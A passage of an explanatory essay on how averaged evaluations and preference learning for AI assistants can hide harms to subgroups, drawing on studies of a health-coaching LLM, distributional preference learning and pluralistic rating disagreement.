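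The audit can also miss large errors within subgroups. Under the router that gives each user their preferred style, average benefit is 0.3 for people who want reassurance and 0.8 for people who want criticism. A judge that scored every comment 0.55 would have a mean residual of zero, although it would overstate benefit by 0.25 for half the users and understate it by 0.25 for the other half. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge this limit and suggest dividing the residuals into ten bins to find errors that cancel out. Bins based on the judge's score would not help here, because every comment has the same score. The service would need to know which users want reassurance and collect enough expert labels for each group.

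### A higher average and a harmed group

In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) report results by group for a health coach that could search the web, run code and send emails. Seven students used it for several days and rated 280 of its 350 replies. Ozolcer and Bae used the log to estimate how different rules for using the tools would have performed.

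Always using a tool had the highest total value, 0.304, compared with 0.044 for never using one. This total value combined satisfaction, tool success and a small engagement score. Satisfaction had more weight for students with low health literacy, and tool success had more weight for the others. The table shows the estimated effect of always using a tool instead of never using one. Satisfaction is measured in standard deviations, and self-efficacy is a person's confidence in their ability to cope with problems.

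| Health literacy | Self-efficacy | Tool success and engagement | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| High | Low | +0.595 | +0.525 |
| Low | Low | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low | High | −0.315 | −1.436 |

The policy with the highest total made students with low literacy and high self-efficacy worse off on both measures, and only one group was better off on both. Without the weights, it also lost its lead to a policy of never using a tool, which scored higher overall on tool success and engagement (0.328 against 0.229) and slightly higher on satisfaction.

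The study is far too small to establish that these groups differ. With seven students in four groups, at least one group had no more than one member, so a "subgroup effect" may be one person's taste. Ozolcer and Bae also had to reconstruct the propensities because the system had not recorded them. The reported figures are hard to reconcile, too. If they were ordinary averages, the group harmed on both measures would need to supply more than half of the replies to explain the overall drop in tool success and engagement. Overall satisfaction would then fall by about one standard deviation, but the reported fall is 0.03. The study is more useful as an example of what to report than as evidence about health coaching.

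### Averaging over groups that nobody recorded

When a log doesn't record which group a user belongs to, learning from preferences combines the groups' preferences in a way that nobody chose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (*Distributional Preference Learning*, 2023) call such unrecorded influences hidden context. They prove that if people compare randomly chosen pairs of options, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited data ranks the options by their average win rates, known as Borda scores.

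Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users come from high-income families and gain 1 unit of benefit from the other content and nothing from the grant information. The remaining 20% gain 10 units from the grant information and nothing from the other content. The grant information has the higher average benefit, 2.0 compared with 0.8, but loses 80% of comparisons. The fitted model therefore scores the other content higher, because a comparison records which option a person prefers but not by how much.

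Collecting more comparisons would not fix this, and neither would randomising the pairs, because the theorem already assumes random pairs. Numerical ratings could help if people used the scale to express how much an answer mattered to them, because Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression on true utilities recovers the average utility. But a thumbs-up has the same value whether the answer was pleasant or changed someone's life.

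People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose three users rank three profiles in the order candid, deferential, brief, and two users rank them deferential, candid, brief. If a profile gets one point each time a user ranks it above another, candid scores eight and deferential scores seven. If the two users falsely rank candid last, its score drops to six and deferential wins.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide distribution can indicate that people disagree for some unrecorded reason. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The method detected the conflict without data on which instructions each rater had received. Penalising responses with uncertain scores also made the preference model much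 less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The distribution does not identify who disagrees or whose interests are at stake.

Recording demographic groups helps only partly, because people within the same group also disagree. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender. Raters gave different scores to the same response in 85.3% of cases, counting even a one-point difference on a five-point scale. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. But agreement within each gender, political or ethnic group was also low, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so most of the disagreement was not between those groups. The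 method of combining ratings also mattered. Models trained on every individual rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than models trained on majority votes.

Even a service that knew every user's group and interests would have to decide how to weigh those interests against each other. Suppose one policy gives 80% of users a benefit of 0.9 and the rest 0.3, while another gives everyone 0.75. The first has the higher average, 0.78, but the second is better for the 20% who would get only 0.3 under the first. A service that reports only the average has chosen the first policy without disclosing this tradeoff.
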